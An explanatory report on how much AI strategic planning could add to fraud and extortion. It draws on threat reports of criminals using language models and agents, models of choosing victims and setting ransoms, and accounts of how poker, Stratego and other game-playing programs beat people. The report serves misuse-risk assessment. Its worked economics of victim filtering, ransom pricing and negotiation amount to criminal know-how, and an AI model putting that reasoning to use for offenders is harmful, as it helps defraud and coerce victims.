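# How much AI strategic planning could add to fraud and coercion

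## What uplift from planning means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems play several strategy games better than any person. They first surpassed people at chess and Go, in which both players see the whole board, and then at poker, in which players hide their cards and bluff. AI systems have also learned to bargain, as Meta's Cicero did in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Winning these games requires planning against people who have plans of their own. Fraud and extortion look broadly similar. The offender wants money that the victim wants to keep, each knows things the other does not, and much depends on who does what in which order. If AI can out-plan people in games, could it also help a criminal out-plan a victim?

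The answer depends heavily on what counts as planning, and on what the criminal could have done anyway.

Strategic planning here means choosing a sequence of actions towards a goal while allowing for how other people will respond. Someone selling a used car plans strategically when she decides which buyer to see first, what price to open with and what she will do if the buyer walks away. A tactic is a single move within a plan, such as one message or one demand. The seller's opening price is a tactic, and it can be good even if the rest of her plan is poor.

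Fraud is obtaining money or another gain by deceiving someone, for example by taking a deposit on a flat the offender does not own. Coercion is making someone act by threatening harm, and extortion is coercion for money or other gain, as when a thief demands payment to keep stolen photographs private. Fraud and coercion can each consist of a single act, but planning matters more in campaigns, where an offender carries out a linked series of acts over days or months, against one victim or thousands.

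Most of the AI systems discussed in this report are language models, which are trained on text and answer and act by producing text. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. An agent is a language model or other AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. A traveller who asks a chatbot for hotel suggestions is using a language model. If the chatbot also compares prices, books the room and rebooks it when the flight changes, it is working as an agent.

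### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an offender achieves with AI than with the best tools otherwise available. The baseline is what the same offender could do without the AI, and a claim about uplift is of little use unless it specifies that baseline.

Suppose a language model produces a workable plan for an extortion. If the offender could have put together an equally good plan from an afternoon of web searches, the uplift is only the time saved. A newcomer with no accomplices might gain a lot from the same plan, but an experienced gang that already works to a better one gains nothing. Researchers therefore have to pick a baseline before they can measure uplift. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary web search.

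The baseline for measuring uplift also changes as offenders gain access to better models. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once an offender has a capable one on his own computer, the uplift from a newer model is only the help it gives beyond what the old one already provides.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of abuse that the company found on its Claude models, defines uplift slightly differently, as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Harm and takings can differ. An extortionist who collects a few hundred pounds may also cause the victim to lose a job, and a campaign can grow more harmful without growing more profitable. Uplift is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's investigators can see what an offender did with Claude, but not how the same crime would have gone without it,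 so outside a controlled test the baseline is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. In fraud, speed is how quickly the offender gets from first contact to payment. Scale is how many victims he can work on at once. Depth is how much he takes from each one, for instance a single deposit, or their savings and identity documents as well.

An invented case shows why these measures do not settle the question about planning. A swindler advertises flats he does not own and asks for a deposit. His weekly takings are

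enquiries × share of enquirers who pay × average payment.

A fraudster working alone can handle 40 enquiries a week. One enquirer in 20 pays, and the average payment is £500, so he takes £1,000 a week from two victims. He then has a language model write his replies, which lets him handle 2,000 enquiries a week. He uses the same adverts and asks for the same deposit at the same point in the conversation, and one enquirer in 20 still pays. He now takes £50,000 a week from 100 victims. This fiftyfold increase in scale does far more harm, but his plan is no better than before, because each enquiry still brings in an average of £25.

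Suppose instead that he gets help deciding which enquirers to drop early, when to ask for money and how much to ask for. His takings per enquiry rise from £25 to £35. At 40 enquiries a week, the better plan earns him an extra £400, far less than the gain from automation. At 2,000 enquiries, it earns him an extra £20,000 a week. So a modest improvement in planning could matter much more to an offender who has already automated than to one who has not.

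Takings per enquiry are still only a rough guide to the quality of a plan. They would probably fall as the swindler reached less promising people, even if his plan stayed the same, and they would rise if his messages became more convincing. Depth is the closest of Anthropic's measures to planning, because a well-chosen order of requests may get an offender further into someone's finances. But a cloned voice or better hacking software might get him just as far.

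### Plans, persuasion, labour and tools

Accounts of AI-enabled crime often run together four kinds of improvement. In the case of the rental swindler they would look like this:

- Better plans: he makes better choices about whom to pursue, what to do next, how much to demand and when to give up.
- Better persuasion: he makes the same choices, but each message is more likely to win trust or to frighten.
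- Cheaper labour: he makes the same choices and sends messages of the same quality, with fewer hours of human work behind each one.
- Better technical tools: he gets forged documents, cloned voices, fake websites or hacking software that he could not have made himself.

This report is about better plans. Other kinds of uplift serve as comparisons, because a rise in fraud that cheap labour can explain is not evidence of better planning.

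It is easy to find otherwise careful work that merges planning with persuasion and labour. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), a survey of how hackers and other offenders use AI, describes what they do after stealing data. They use AI to summarise the files, work out ransom amounts and what a victim is most sensitive about, write the extortion messages, and run chatbots that deal with the victim. Setting the ransom is planning, writing the messages is persuasion, and summarising files and staffing the chat are mostly labour. The distinction may not matter much to a company defending its network, but it matters a great deal for judging what AI planning adds. The survey doesn't say whether ransoms set this way were any better than a criminal's own guess.

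Most of the malicious AI use Microsoft observed consisted of producing text, code or media, while human operators kept control of objectives, targeting and deployment. Offenders had begun to experiment with agents that make decisions in repeated steps, but Microsoft had not seen this at scale and said it was limited by reliability and operational risk. Anthropic found much more autonomy in the hacking operations it studied, some of which ran for hours or days with minimal human input. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, turning the results into money and reviewing the AI's work.

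Anthropic's economic interpretation is that autonomy cuts the skill and labour each campaign needs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. The swindler with 2,000 enquiries roughly fits this pattern. So does a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic disrupted, where AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks without any new technique for misusing the models. OpenAI similarly reported, in a threat report quoted by CyberScoop, that the offenders it had banned were "building AI into their existing workflows" rather than designing new ones around it.

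This is decent evidence that labour has been the larger gain so far, but weaker evidence that planning gains are absent. An offender could hand the planning steps in an existing workflow to a model, and an investigator would still see the same workflow. Each company also sees only some of what offenders do. An offender who asks an open-weight model on his own machine for strategic advice leaves no record with any developer.

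The categories also affect one another. Cheap labour can change which plan is best, because victims who were not worth an hour of a person's time may be worth a few pence of computing. Anthropic makes this point about targets that used to be marginal. The offender's plan changes and his profits rise because labour is cheaper, and he needs no skill at planning. Scale may also improve planning, since someone who holds 2,000 conversations a week has far more chances to learn by trial and error which order of requests is profitable. The cleanest test would change only who makes the decisions and keep the messages, the number of targets and the software the same, but real cases almost never allow that comparison.

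### Where the worry came from

Concern about AI and crime predates today's language models, but for most of its history planning was a minor part of it. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) looked about five years ahead and argued mainly that AI could take over the labour that limits attacks. Attackers had long faced a trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. A fraudulent email tailored to one person works better than a generic one, but someone has to choose the target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible. If AI did that work, attackers could tailor their attacks and still reach many people.

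Brundage and colleagues also noted that AI systems were by then far better than the top-ranked players at chess and Go, and they saw no principled reason why human performance should be the ceiling for many other tasks, including harmful ones. One of their scenarios involved software that chooses victims by estimating their wealth and willingness to pay, which is a planning decision in the sense used here. But they cautioned that a task suits AI if a perfect simulation of it exists, if signs of progress come quickly, if there are plenty of records of people doing it well, or if it needs little common sense. Chess meets all four conditions, while talking a stranger out of her savings does not obviously meet any of them, though gangs that keep good records may have enough examples to meet the third.

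An expert ranking of AI-enabled crimes published in 2020 did not include planning as such. Academics, police, officials and people from business rated possible crimes by harm, profit, feasibility and difficulty of prevention, and ranked faked audio and video highest. Large-scale blackmail was also in the group of greatest concern. The participants thought it would be profitable but relatively hard to carry out, because it needs a lot of data and several AI techniques working together.

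Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) names planning, but only as part of a broader category. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, proposed categories for how attackers use large language models (LLMs). The last, "LLM-advised resource development", covered building tools, modifying tools and "strategic operational planning". Microsoft also classified how five hacking groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had used LLMs, and placed none of them in this category. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation, coding help and drafting, and neither company had yet seen a particularly novel attack. OpenAI later applied Microsoft's categories to the activity of another hacking group, SweetSpecter, whose requests concerned scripting and software vulnerabilities.

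The 2024 list is best read as a record of what security researchers thought worth watching for at the time. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the groups Microsoft described mainly carried out espionage, which has little direct bearing on how a scammer handles a victim.

*How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, which outlines the UK AI Security Institute's programme on criminal misuse, gives planning a more prominent place. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, lists "advanced planning and reasoning" as one of the three capabilities that concern it most, along with realistic audio, images and video, and agents that act on their own. It says it worries that a model could combine reasoning with web search to help design sophisticated attack strategies and adapt them. This is much closer to the question about games than anything in the earlier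 lists, because adapting a strategy means responding to what the other side does. The institute's method is to map the stages of a crime, ask at which stages AI could make the offender more successful, and then build formal measurements of how much uplift a model gives. The outline gives a reason to look for uplift from planning, but it doesn't measure or estimate that uplift.

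## The decisions in a fraud or extortion campaign and what better ones are worth

The map of fraud that Mai and colleagues at the institute drew from UK law and reported incidents has six stages:

- Planning and preparation: choosing the type of crime, the method and the kind of victim, and gathering the tools.
- Reconnaissance: finding out about a person or group and looking for weaknesses.
- Falsification: faking a trusted person, organisation, website, profile or document.
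- Engagement: making contact, building rapport, and deceiving the target into handing over money or information.
- Evasion: changing behaviour to avoid detection, partly by learning from earlier attempts.
- Scaling: reaching more targets, for instance through several channels at once.

Strategic planning happens at most of the stages, though only the first has "planning" in its name. The rental swindler plans when he chooses a city to advertise in, and again during engagement, when he decides whether to press a hesitant enquirer for the deposit today or wait until tomorrow. Falsification involves less strategic planning, because forging a tenancy agreement takes skill with documents but little thought about how the enquirer will respond.

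The map sorts activities but doesn't show who makes the decisions in a criminal organisation or how much money depends on each one. People who have worked inside scam compounds can say more about both.

### How a scam compound divides the work

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds affection or friendship with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where much of the workforce is trafficked. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders: 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

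In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and building trust. The other 13%, roughly 40 people, took the money from victims and handled strategy, money laundering and the technical systems.

The junior workers follow detailed playbooks and have quotas to meet. In the first few conversations they find out the target's job, family background and investment experience, and one trafficking survivor recalled that "the team" then decided whether to carry on. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply, keep expressing doubts or never warm to the invented persona. Once a worker has won a promising victim's trust, he must hand the victim over to senior specialists, who handle the fake investment and press for larger and larger sums. Insiders consistently said this is because extraction is short and a mistake during it can waste weeks of work. They said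 it also calls for improvising and reading how the victim feels, which a playbook can't fully prepare workers to do.

So most of the staff carry out other people's decisions. The 87% measures labour and is a poor guide to where planning matters. Replacing every junior worker with software could save a lot of labour without changing the planning, which is done by a few dozen seniors. If they had better judgement, takings could rise with the same headcount. It is hard to say by how much, because the staffing figure comes from a single division, most of the interviewees were too junior to have seen much of how their superiors made decisions, and the syndicates' faith in their specialists is not evidence of how much more a specialist extracts than a novice would.

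The accounts do show which decisions call for planning:

- Whom to pursue, out of all the people who reply.
- How long to invest in someone before expecting anything back.
- When to ask. An early request can arouse suspicion, and a late one costs extra labour.
- How much to demand, at first and afterwards.
- How to answer resistance, such as doubts, delays or a request to withdraw money.
- When to stop, because the victim has nothing left, will never pay or has become a risk.

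An extortionist faces much the same decisions, except that he puts his effort into making a threat believable. Researchers have fairly precise models of whom to pursue and how much to demand, which give some idea of what a better decision is worth. Timing and resistance are harder to model, because they depend on how one person's state of mind changes during a conversation.

### What a better choice of victim is worth

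Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that scammers benefit from mentioning Nigeria because emails about a fortune stuck there are so notorious. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who answer takes a lot of time, and many of them will see through the story before they send any money. An outlandish email puts most of those people off at the start. A more plausible one would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit, because the scammer would spend so much time on people who never pay.

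This is an argument from economics. Herley did not have scammers' accounts to test it on, and scammers may simply copy one another's emails. But the model applies to any fraud in which pursuing someone takes effort.

Suppose an offender can reach N people. A fraction d of them are viable, which means they will pay if he pursues them, and each brings a net gain of G. Pursuing anyone else wastes effort worth C. He can't see who is viable, so he relies on a filter, such as the wording of an email or the questions a junior worker asks. The filter keeps a fraction tp of the viable people (true positives) and wrongly keeps a fraction fp of everyone else (false positives). His expected gain is

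(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N.

An invented example shows how much a campaign's profit can depend on the filter. Of 1,000,000 contacts, 1,000 are viable targets worth $2,000 each. The filter catches half of them, which brings in $1 million. It also wrongly keeps 5% of the other 999,000 contacts. Those 49,950 wasted conversations cost $20 each, or $999,000 in total, which leaves the offender with $1,000.

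With a better filter that still catches half of the viable people but wrongly keeps only 1% of the rest, the waste falls to about $200,000 and his net gain rises to about $800,000. He has the same contacts and the same 500 victims, so the whole improvement comes from talking to fewer people who aren't viable.

If a wasted conversation costs $2 instead of $20, even the poor filter leaves him with about $900,000, and the better one adds only about $80,000. The table extends the example to conversations that cost 20 cents and to an offender who doesn't filter at all.

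| Net gain when a wasted conversation costs: | $20 | $2 | $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter: pursues everyone | loss of about $18 million | about $2,000 | about $1.8 million |
| Filter that wrongly keeps 5% | about $1,000 | about $900,000 | about $990,000 |
| Filter that wrongly keeps 1% | about $800,000 | about $980,000 | about $998,000 |

The better filter saves the offender 39,960 conversations, so its value depends entirely on the cost of a conversation. At 20 cents each, he makes the most money with no filter, because each filter excludes 500 people who would have paid. Cheap labour can therefore replace good selection, and if it is cheap enough, filtering reduces his profit.

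The rental swindler, by contrast, gained far more from better planning once he had automated, because he faced a different kind of decision. Avoiding hopeless prospects saves labour, so it matters less as labour gets cheaper. A better-judged request raises what each victim pays, so it is worth more when automation increases the number of victims. Both effects could appear in the same scam compound. If AI made first contact almost free, early filtering would hardly matter, but passing the wrong prospects on to the senior specialists would still waste their expensive time.

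Where selection still matters, it is difficult to do well. An offender can always reduce false positives by keeping only the most promising people, but then he misses more of the viable ones. To reduce false positives while still catching half of the viable people, he needs better information or better judgement. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* makes a comparison with medicine. Mammograms pick out 94% of true cases and wrongly flag about 6.5% of the rest, a ratio of roughly 14 to 1. The better filter in the example has a ratio of 50 to 1. The comparison is rough, because a stricter test can reach a higher ratio by missing more cases, but medicine has had decades of work and millions of examples to learn from.

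A fraudster whose victims are rare has few examples to learn from. Herley calls this a Catch-22: the fraudster needs an accurate filter to find enough victims to make a profit, but he needs many victims to learn what an accurate filter looks like. Large syndicates with good records may have solved this problem, but most newcomers haven't. A language model might help a newcomer because it has general knowledge about people that his own records lack. We can't tell from the model of targeting how well that knowledge predicts who will pay.

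Luck also matters when victims are rare. Herley considers an offender who finds one victim in every thousand attempts, at $20 an attempt. With $10,000 he can afford 500 attempts, which leaves about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. A small operator therefore has to be choosier than the formula implies. Cheap labour also reduces this risk. At $2 an attempt, it would be less than 1% on the same budget.

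### What a better demand is worth

An extortionist has to name a price without knowing what the victim is willing to pay. Economists have studied this most closely for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Many ransomware groups now also steal the files and threaten to publish them. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) treats the ransom as a pricing problem much like a monopolist's.

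Suppose the most each victim would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and collecting a payment costs nothing. If an extortionist asks everyone for $20,000, 80% pay and he averages $16,000 per victim. If he asks for $80,000, 20% pay and the average is the same. His best single price is $50,000, which half of the victims pay, for an average of $25,000. If he knew each victim's limit, he could ask for just under it, and everyone would pay, for an average of about $50,000.

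Perfect knowledge therefore doubles his average take in this example, but partial knowledge adds much less. Suppose he can tell only whether a victim's limit is above or below $50,000. He asks the upper half for $50,000, which they all pay, and the lower half for $25,000, which half of them pay. His average rises from $25,000 with a single price to $31,250, which is a quarter of the gain from perfect knowledge.

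But the doubling depends on the even spread. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at a celebration day on the University of Kent's campus how much they valued the files on their computers. The most profitable single ransom was about £950. Only around 10% would pay it, for an average of £99 per victim. The mean valuation was £547, so an extortionist who knew each person's limit and charged it would have earned more than five times as much. These are hypothetical answers from a small sample, and a few very high ones probably account for much of the gap. Even so, individual pricing is worth more when a few victims would pay far more than the rest.

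*Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) cites an analysis of negotiation transcripts which found that a victim's financial statement is one of the first things ransomware groups search for, and that the more sophisticated groups also look for insurance policies. Insurance can raise or lower the demand, depending on what it covers. Suppose a firm would lose $1 million by refusing to pay. If its policy covers $800,000 of that loss, the most it should rationally pay is $200,000. If the policy also pays $500,000 towards a ransom, that maximum rises to $700,000.

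Perdikakis also models insurers who know that attackers will read the policies. In this case, insurers write policies that make it cheap for victims to refuse demands, and attackers end up worse off than if nobody had insurance. This matters for judging AI planning because an offender's gain from better information can shrink once the other side adapts.

Stolen data are harder to price than locked files. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright note in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* that attackers struggle to estimate what the data are worth, and that victims are often unsure whether anything was taken.

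Even an extortionist who knows the most a victim would pay may not get all of it if the victim can haggle. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues apply a standard model in which the two sides take turns making offers and both lose money from delay. Suppose the victim's files are worth $100,000. If each week of delay costs the victim 10% of that value and the extortionist only 1% of the ransom, he can open at about $92,000 and the victim does best to accept. If delay costs them both 10%, he can ask for only about $53,000. The difference comes from his ability to wait, which has little to do with how well he plans.

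The same economists argued that extortionists should refuse to bargain, because once people learn that the price can come down, every later victim will hold out for a discount. They expected the groups that never gave discounts to earn the most and the others to copy them.

Later evidence doesn't fit that prediction well. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (2025), Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied police and incident-response records of 481 attacks on organisations, along with 237 negotiation transcripts published online. Victims paid more often after a high opening demand and a large discount than after a low, fixed demand. LockBit 3.0, which conceded little, was paid in only 7% of its published negotiations, compared with 31–35% for three more flexible groups.

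Much of the outcome of an extortion attempt seems to depend on who the victim is and how well prepared they are. Attackers tend to save negotiation for victims who look worth the effort, and the victims who keep talking are those with most reason to pay. In the transcripts, the size of the discount no longer predicted payment once Meurs and colleagues controlled for the number of messages exchanged. In the incident records, victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. The data can't separate a good negotiator from an easy victim, so they neither show nor rule out that skilful negotiation brings in more money.

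### Why paying may not end the threat

An extortionist promises to do no harm in exchange for money, but payment does not bind him to keep that promise. After being paid, he still has the stolen photographs or the key to the files, and he can demand more.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, reason backwards from the last move. After a payment, the attacker can either restore the files or delete them, and deleting takes less effort. If he is anonymous and has no reputation to protect, he deletes them, so the victim, foreseeing this, refuses to pay. Without a working reputation system, the game has only one equilibrium, in which the victim refuses and the attacker destroys the files. Paying makes sense only if the attacker's reputation is worth more to him than the effort of restoring the files, and if the ransom is less than the files are worth and the victim can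 afford it.

Large ransomware groups have therefore had a reason to behave reliably, and for a time most seem to have done so. Of the 119 victims who paid in the records that Meurs and colleagues studied, 3 never received a key, 8 received one that at first worked badly or not at all, and at least 9 faced a further demand. One organisation paid €10,000 and then heard that the price was per server, which brought the total to about €1.3 million. A manufacturer paid for three keys but received only one, and it persuaded the attacker to hand over the other two by pointing out that the episode would damage his reputation. The researchers think these counts are probably too low, because victims do not always report what happens after they pay.

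A promise to delete stolen data is harder to believe than a promise to unlock files, because a victim can test a key but can't check that every copy of the data is gone. When police took down LockBit in 2024, they found that the group had kept data it had promised to delete. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from the incident-response firm Coveware, describes a more recent case involving Klue, a software company that attackers compromised in June 2026. After a reported payment to have the stolen data deleted, a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it, and the threats continued. Among Coveware's clients, the share paying when attackers stole data without locking files fell to a record low of 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware attributes the fall to growing doubt about what victims get for paying. Its clients have professional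 advice, so other victims may pay more often.

A victim also has to believe a threat before paying. Carrying it out takes effort and ends the extortionist's hold over that victim, so he benefits mainly by frightening the next one. An established group therefore has more reason to follow through than someone making a single threat.

Better planning could help with part of this, because a group that didn't make a second demand would protect its income from later victims. But even with a good plan, a group can't prove that it has deleted a file, and its campaign will earn less if other criminals have taught victims that paying is useless.

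### What the models leave out

In Herley's model, a person is either viable or not before the offender makes contact. But romance-baiting scammers spend weeks persuading people to send money they would never have sent to a stranger. The model can estimate the value of choosing the right person to contact, but not the value of deciding well how to answer that person's doubts or when to make the request. Syndicates reserve those two decisions for their specialists.

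It also treats every viable victim as worth the same, but real takings are very uneven. The median ransom payment among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000, while the average was almost $1.9 million, largely because one group had extracted a few huge payments from law firms with sensitive files. When a handful of victims bring in most of the money, choosing targets well can be worth far more than the $2,000 example suggests, even to an offender with cheap labour.

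Herley assumes a single offender who knows how common viable victims are and runs a negligible risk of arrest. Rivals reduce the supply of victims, and an offender who misjudges how common they are can lose heavily. The models of ransom pricing also leave out most of the work of turning a crime into usable money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the example of stolen bank passwords, which are easy to collect in bulk but hard to cash in. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need recruits to receive the money and send it on, and those recruits soon become useless. A better plan for deceiving victims brings in little if the offender is already short of recruits.

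The bargaining models also assume a victim who weighs the consequences and thinks several moves ahead. That is a fair approximation for a company with lawyers and a hired negotiator, but a much worse one for a teenager whose blackmailer has given her an hour to pay. According to the models, she should refuse an anonymous stranger with no reputation to lose, but fear or shame may lead her to pay anyway. An offender who judges fear well might therefore gain more than the pricing example allows.

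Some coercion isn't about money. People who threaten a witness want silence, and people who threaten a former partner may want obedience. They still have to decide whom to threaten, when, and what to do if the threat fails, but they have no ransom to optimise, and profit doesn't measure the harm they cause.

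## How AI beats people in games with hidden information

An extortionist doesn't know how much the victim would pay, and the victim doesn't know whether the extortionist would carry out the threat. Poker players face the same kind of uncertainty. Poker is called an imperfect-information game because players can't see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards, whereas chess players can see the whole board.

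Hidden information changes what makes a plan good. A chess player can look for the best move in a position and make it every time that position comes up. In poker, every bet gives the opponent information about the player's cards, and if she bets only with strong cards, opponents will soon stop calling. She has to mix her actions so that opponents can't infer her cards from them, and the hard part is working out how often to take each action.

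### A small bluffing game

Suppose there is $1 in the pot. Half the time the bettor has a strong hand, which wins if the players compare cards, and otherwise she has a weak hand, which loses. Only she knows which she has. She can check, in which case they compare cards for the pot, or bet another $1. If she bets, her opponent can fold and let her take the pot, or call by matching her $1 and compare cards.

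If she never bluffs, he should fold whenever she bets, so she wins $1 with a strong hand and nothing with a weak one, an average of $0.50. If she bluffs with every weak hand, he should always call, so she wins $2 with a strong hand (the pot and his dollar) and loses $1 with a weak one, also an average of $0.50.

She can do better by bluffing with only some of her weak hands. A call risks $1 to win $2, so he breaks even by calling if one bet in three is a bluff. Since she bets with all her strong hands, this happens when she bluffs with half her weak ones. A bluff risks $1 to win $1, so she breaks even by bluffing if he folds half the time. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Her strong hands earn $1 when he folds and $2 when he calls, or $1.50 on average, and her weak hands earn nothing on average. She therefore averages $0.75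 per hand, 50% more than she could without bluffing.

Her bluffs earn nothing themselves, but they make her strong hands earn more. He can't tell the bluffs from real bets, so he has to call half the time, and he loses when her hand is strong. She has to choose her bluffs at random, because he could learn to spot a pattern such as bluffing on every second weak hand. A ransomware group that says it has stolen a company's data is in a similar position, since victims often can't check. If nearly all such claims were true, victims would also pay some groups whose claims were false.

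A person can solve this game on paper, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a popular form of poker, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. How often a player should choose each action at one point can also depend on what they would have done at others. Programs that play such games well use regret minimisation, reinforcement learning through self-play, search during play, or a combination of these.

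### Regret minimisation and the poker programs

In regret minimisation, a program plays against itself and keeps a running score for every action at every decision point. The score, called regret, measures how much better the program would have done by choosing that action than by playing as it did.

For example, the program might start by bluffing half the time when the bettor has a weak hand, while the copy playing her opponent folds 80% of the time. A bluff earns $0.60 on average and a check earns nothing, so the program's mixture earns $0.30. The program adds $0.30 to its regret for bluffing and subtracts $0.30 from its regret for checking. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, so next time it always bluffs. The copy would now do better by calling, so its regret for calling builds up, it calls more often, and bluffing starts to lose money. The two strategies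 can keep swinging back and forth, but their averages over all the hands move towards the equilibrium of bluffing half the time and folding half the time. Mathematicians have proved that the averages move towards an equilibrium in any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) used this method to build Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. The full game was too big to solve directly, so they grouped similar hands and similar bets together and had the program solve the smaller game. Over 20 days in January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, so if it were $100, Libratus would have won $14.70 a hand. The professionals tried to find weaknesses in its play, and each night Libratus helped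 repair these by working out replies to the unfamiliar bet sizes they had used most.

Poker usually has more than two players. In such games, regret minimisation may not find an equilibrium, and a player who follows one can still lose. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, used the method anyway. Their program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player hold'em, each time against five professionals from a pool of 13 who had all won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.025, so it was probably the better player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

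### Self-play with neural networks

Regret minimisation is a form of self-play, in which an AI improves by playing very many games against copies of itself. The poker programs kept a separate score for each group of similar situations. That is impractical in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, because there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements.

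Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a neural network, which can handle new positions because they resemble ones it has seen. The network plays against a copy of itself, and the training software then increases the probability of the decisions that led to a win. Hidden information can make this process cycle between strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one copy plays rock too often, the other learns to play paper, and the first then learns to play scissors.

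In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2026), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues damped these cycles in their Stratego program, Ataraxos. They limited how far each update could change the network and kept pulling its play back towards randomness. Both the updates and the pull were large at first and shrank during training. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast but became predictable and was often easy to exploit.

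The program Ataraxos learned Stratego without seeing any human games. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else, and it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The researchers spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could study them, paid him extra for each win or draw, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice. Players said that its pieces were unusually hard to read, and that it avoided some common bluffs while making others that people consider far too risky. It also seemed uncannily lucky, with opponents apparently making just the moves it needed.

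In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a simpler version of the approach. In Generals.io, an online war game, each player builds up an army and tries to capture the other's base. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, so they can feint on one side and attack on the other. During training, the program's only feedback was whether it had won. An untrained program moves at random and almost never finds a distant base, so the researchers started with the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart.

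The program played on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. In a record that runs a few months longer, it won 189 games and lost 67 against one of the two strongest human players, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other.

Straka and colleagues also found signs that the network had learned to infer what it couldn't see. After the two armies met but before the enemy base came into view, one part of the network focused most strongly on the small patch of the map containing the base on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. Nobody had trained it separately to locate the base. It isn't clear how much the program relied on this part when choosing moves.

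### Search during play

Search means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. Chess programs have done it for decades, but the ordinary version fails when information is hidden. In the bluffing game, if the opponent folds half the time, a player with a weak hand earns nothing on average whether she bluffs or checks. A simple search would therefore rate bluffing every time as no worse than checking, but the opponent could then call every time. The search fails because it treats his behaviour as fixed, when his best reply depends on how often she bluffs.

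The poker program Pluribus handles hidden information in two ways. It works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances those choices against one another, and only then looks up the action for its actual hand. It also allows for the other players folding, calling or raising more later in the hand, so it gives a low score to an unbalanced plan, which they could exploit by switching styles.

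Fog of War chess hides far more than poker does. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and a player may have to consider millions of possible positions. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, built a program for it called Obscuro, which chooses each move as follows:

1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to about a million.
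2. It picks a few hundred of them at random.
3. It builds a tree of possible moves from those positions, and includes others that the opponent might believe to be the real one.
4. It uses regret minimisation to find an approximate equilibrium for that tree.
5. It extends the tree along promising lines and solves it again, until its time runs out.
6. It makes one of the moves in the resulting strategy, choosing at random among three at most.

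Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on the website chess.com by 16 games to 4, and won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength. With the cap on randomness in the last step, it scored 70% over 1,000 games against a version without the cap. But that opponent was a fixed program, which couldn't learn to predict Obscuro as a person might over many games.

Ataraxos also searches ahead when choosing a move. A second neural network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays each candidate move forward many times from those guesses to see which works best. Searching made it stronger, but only while the search stayed close to the strategy it had learned in training. When Sokota and colleagues removed that restriction, Ataraxos played much worse than with no search at all. The search had tuned its moves to the way the program itself would reply, and other opponents replied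 differently. A criminal's planning software could fail in the same way, because a detailed plan built on a wrong idea of how the victim will react may do worse than a cruder one.

### What "superhuman" means here

The researchers call these programs superhuman because they beat the strongest people available over enough games that luck is an unlikely explanation. None of them plays perfectly. The Generals.io program lost about a quarter of its games against the player the game's community considers the best ever. Straka and colleagues estimate from its results that it would break even against someone rated about 132, while the highest-rated person it played was rated 109.

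The strength of the opponents matters as much as the score. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won 42 of 50 games on a public website in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had already left that site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

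People can also catch up. Brown and Sandholm note that programs that had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II began to lose once people had practiced more against them. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness like this in Ataraxos, so their match is fairly good evidence that it doesn't have an obvious one. Obscuro's match is weaker evidence because it lasted only two days.

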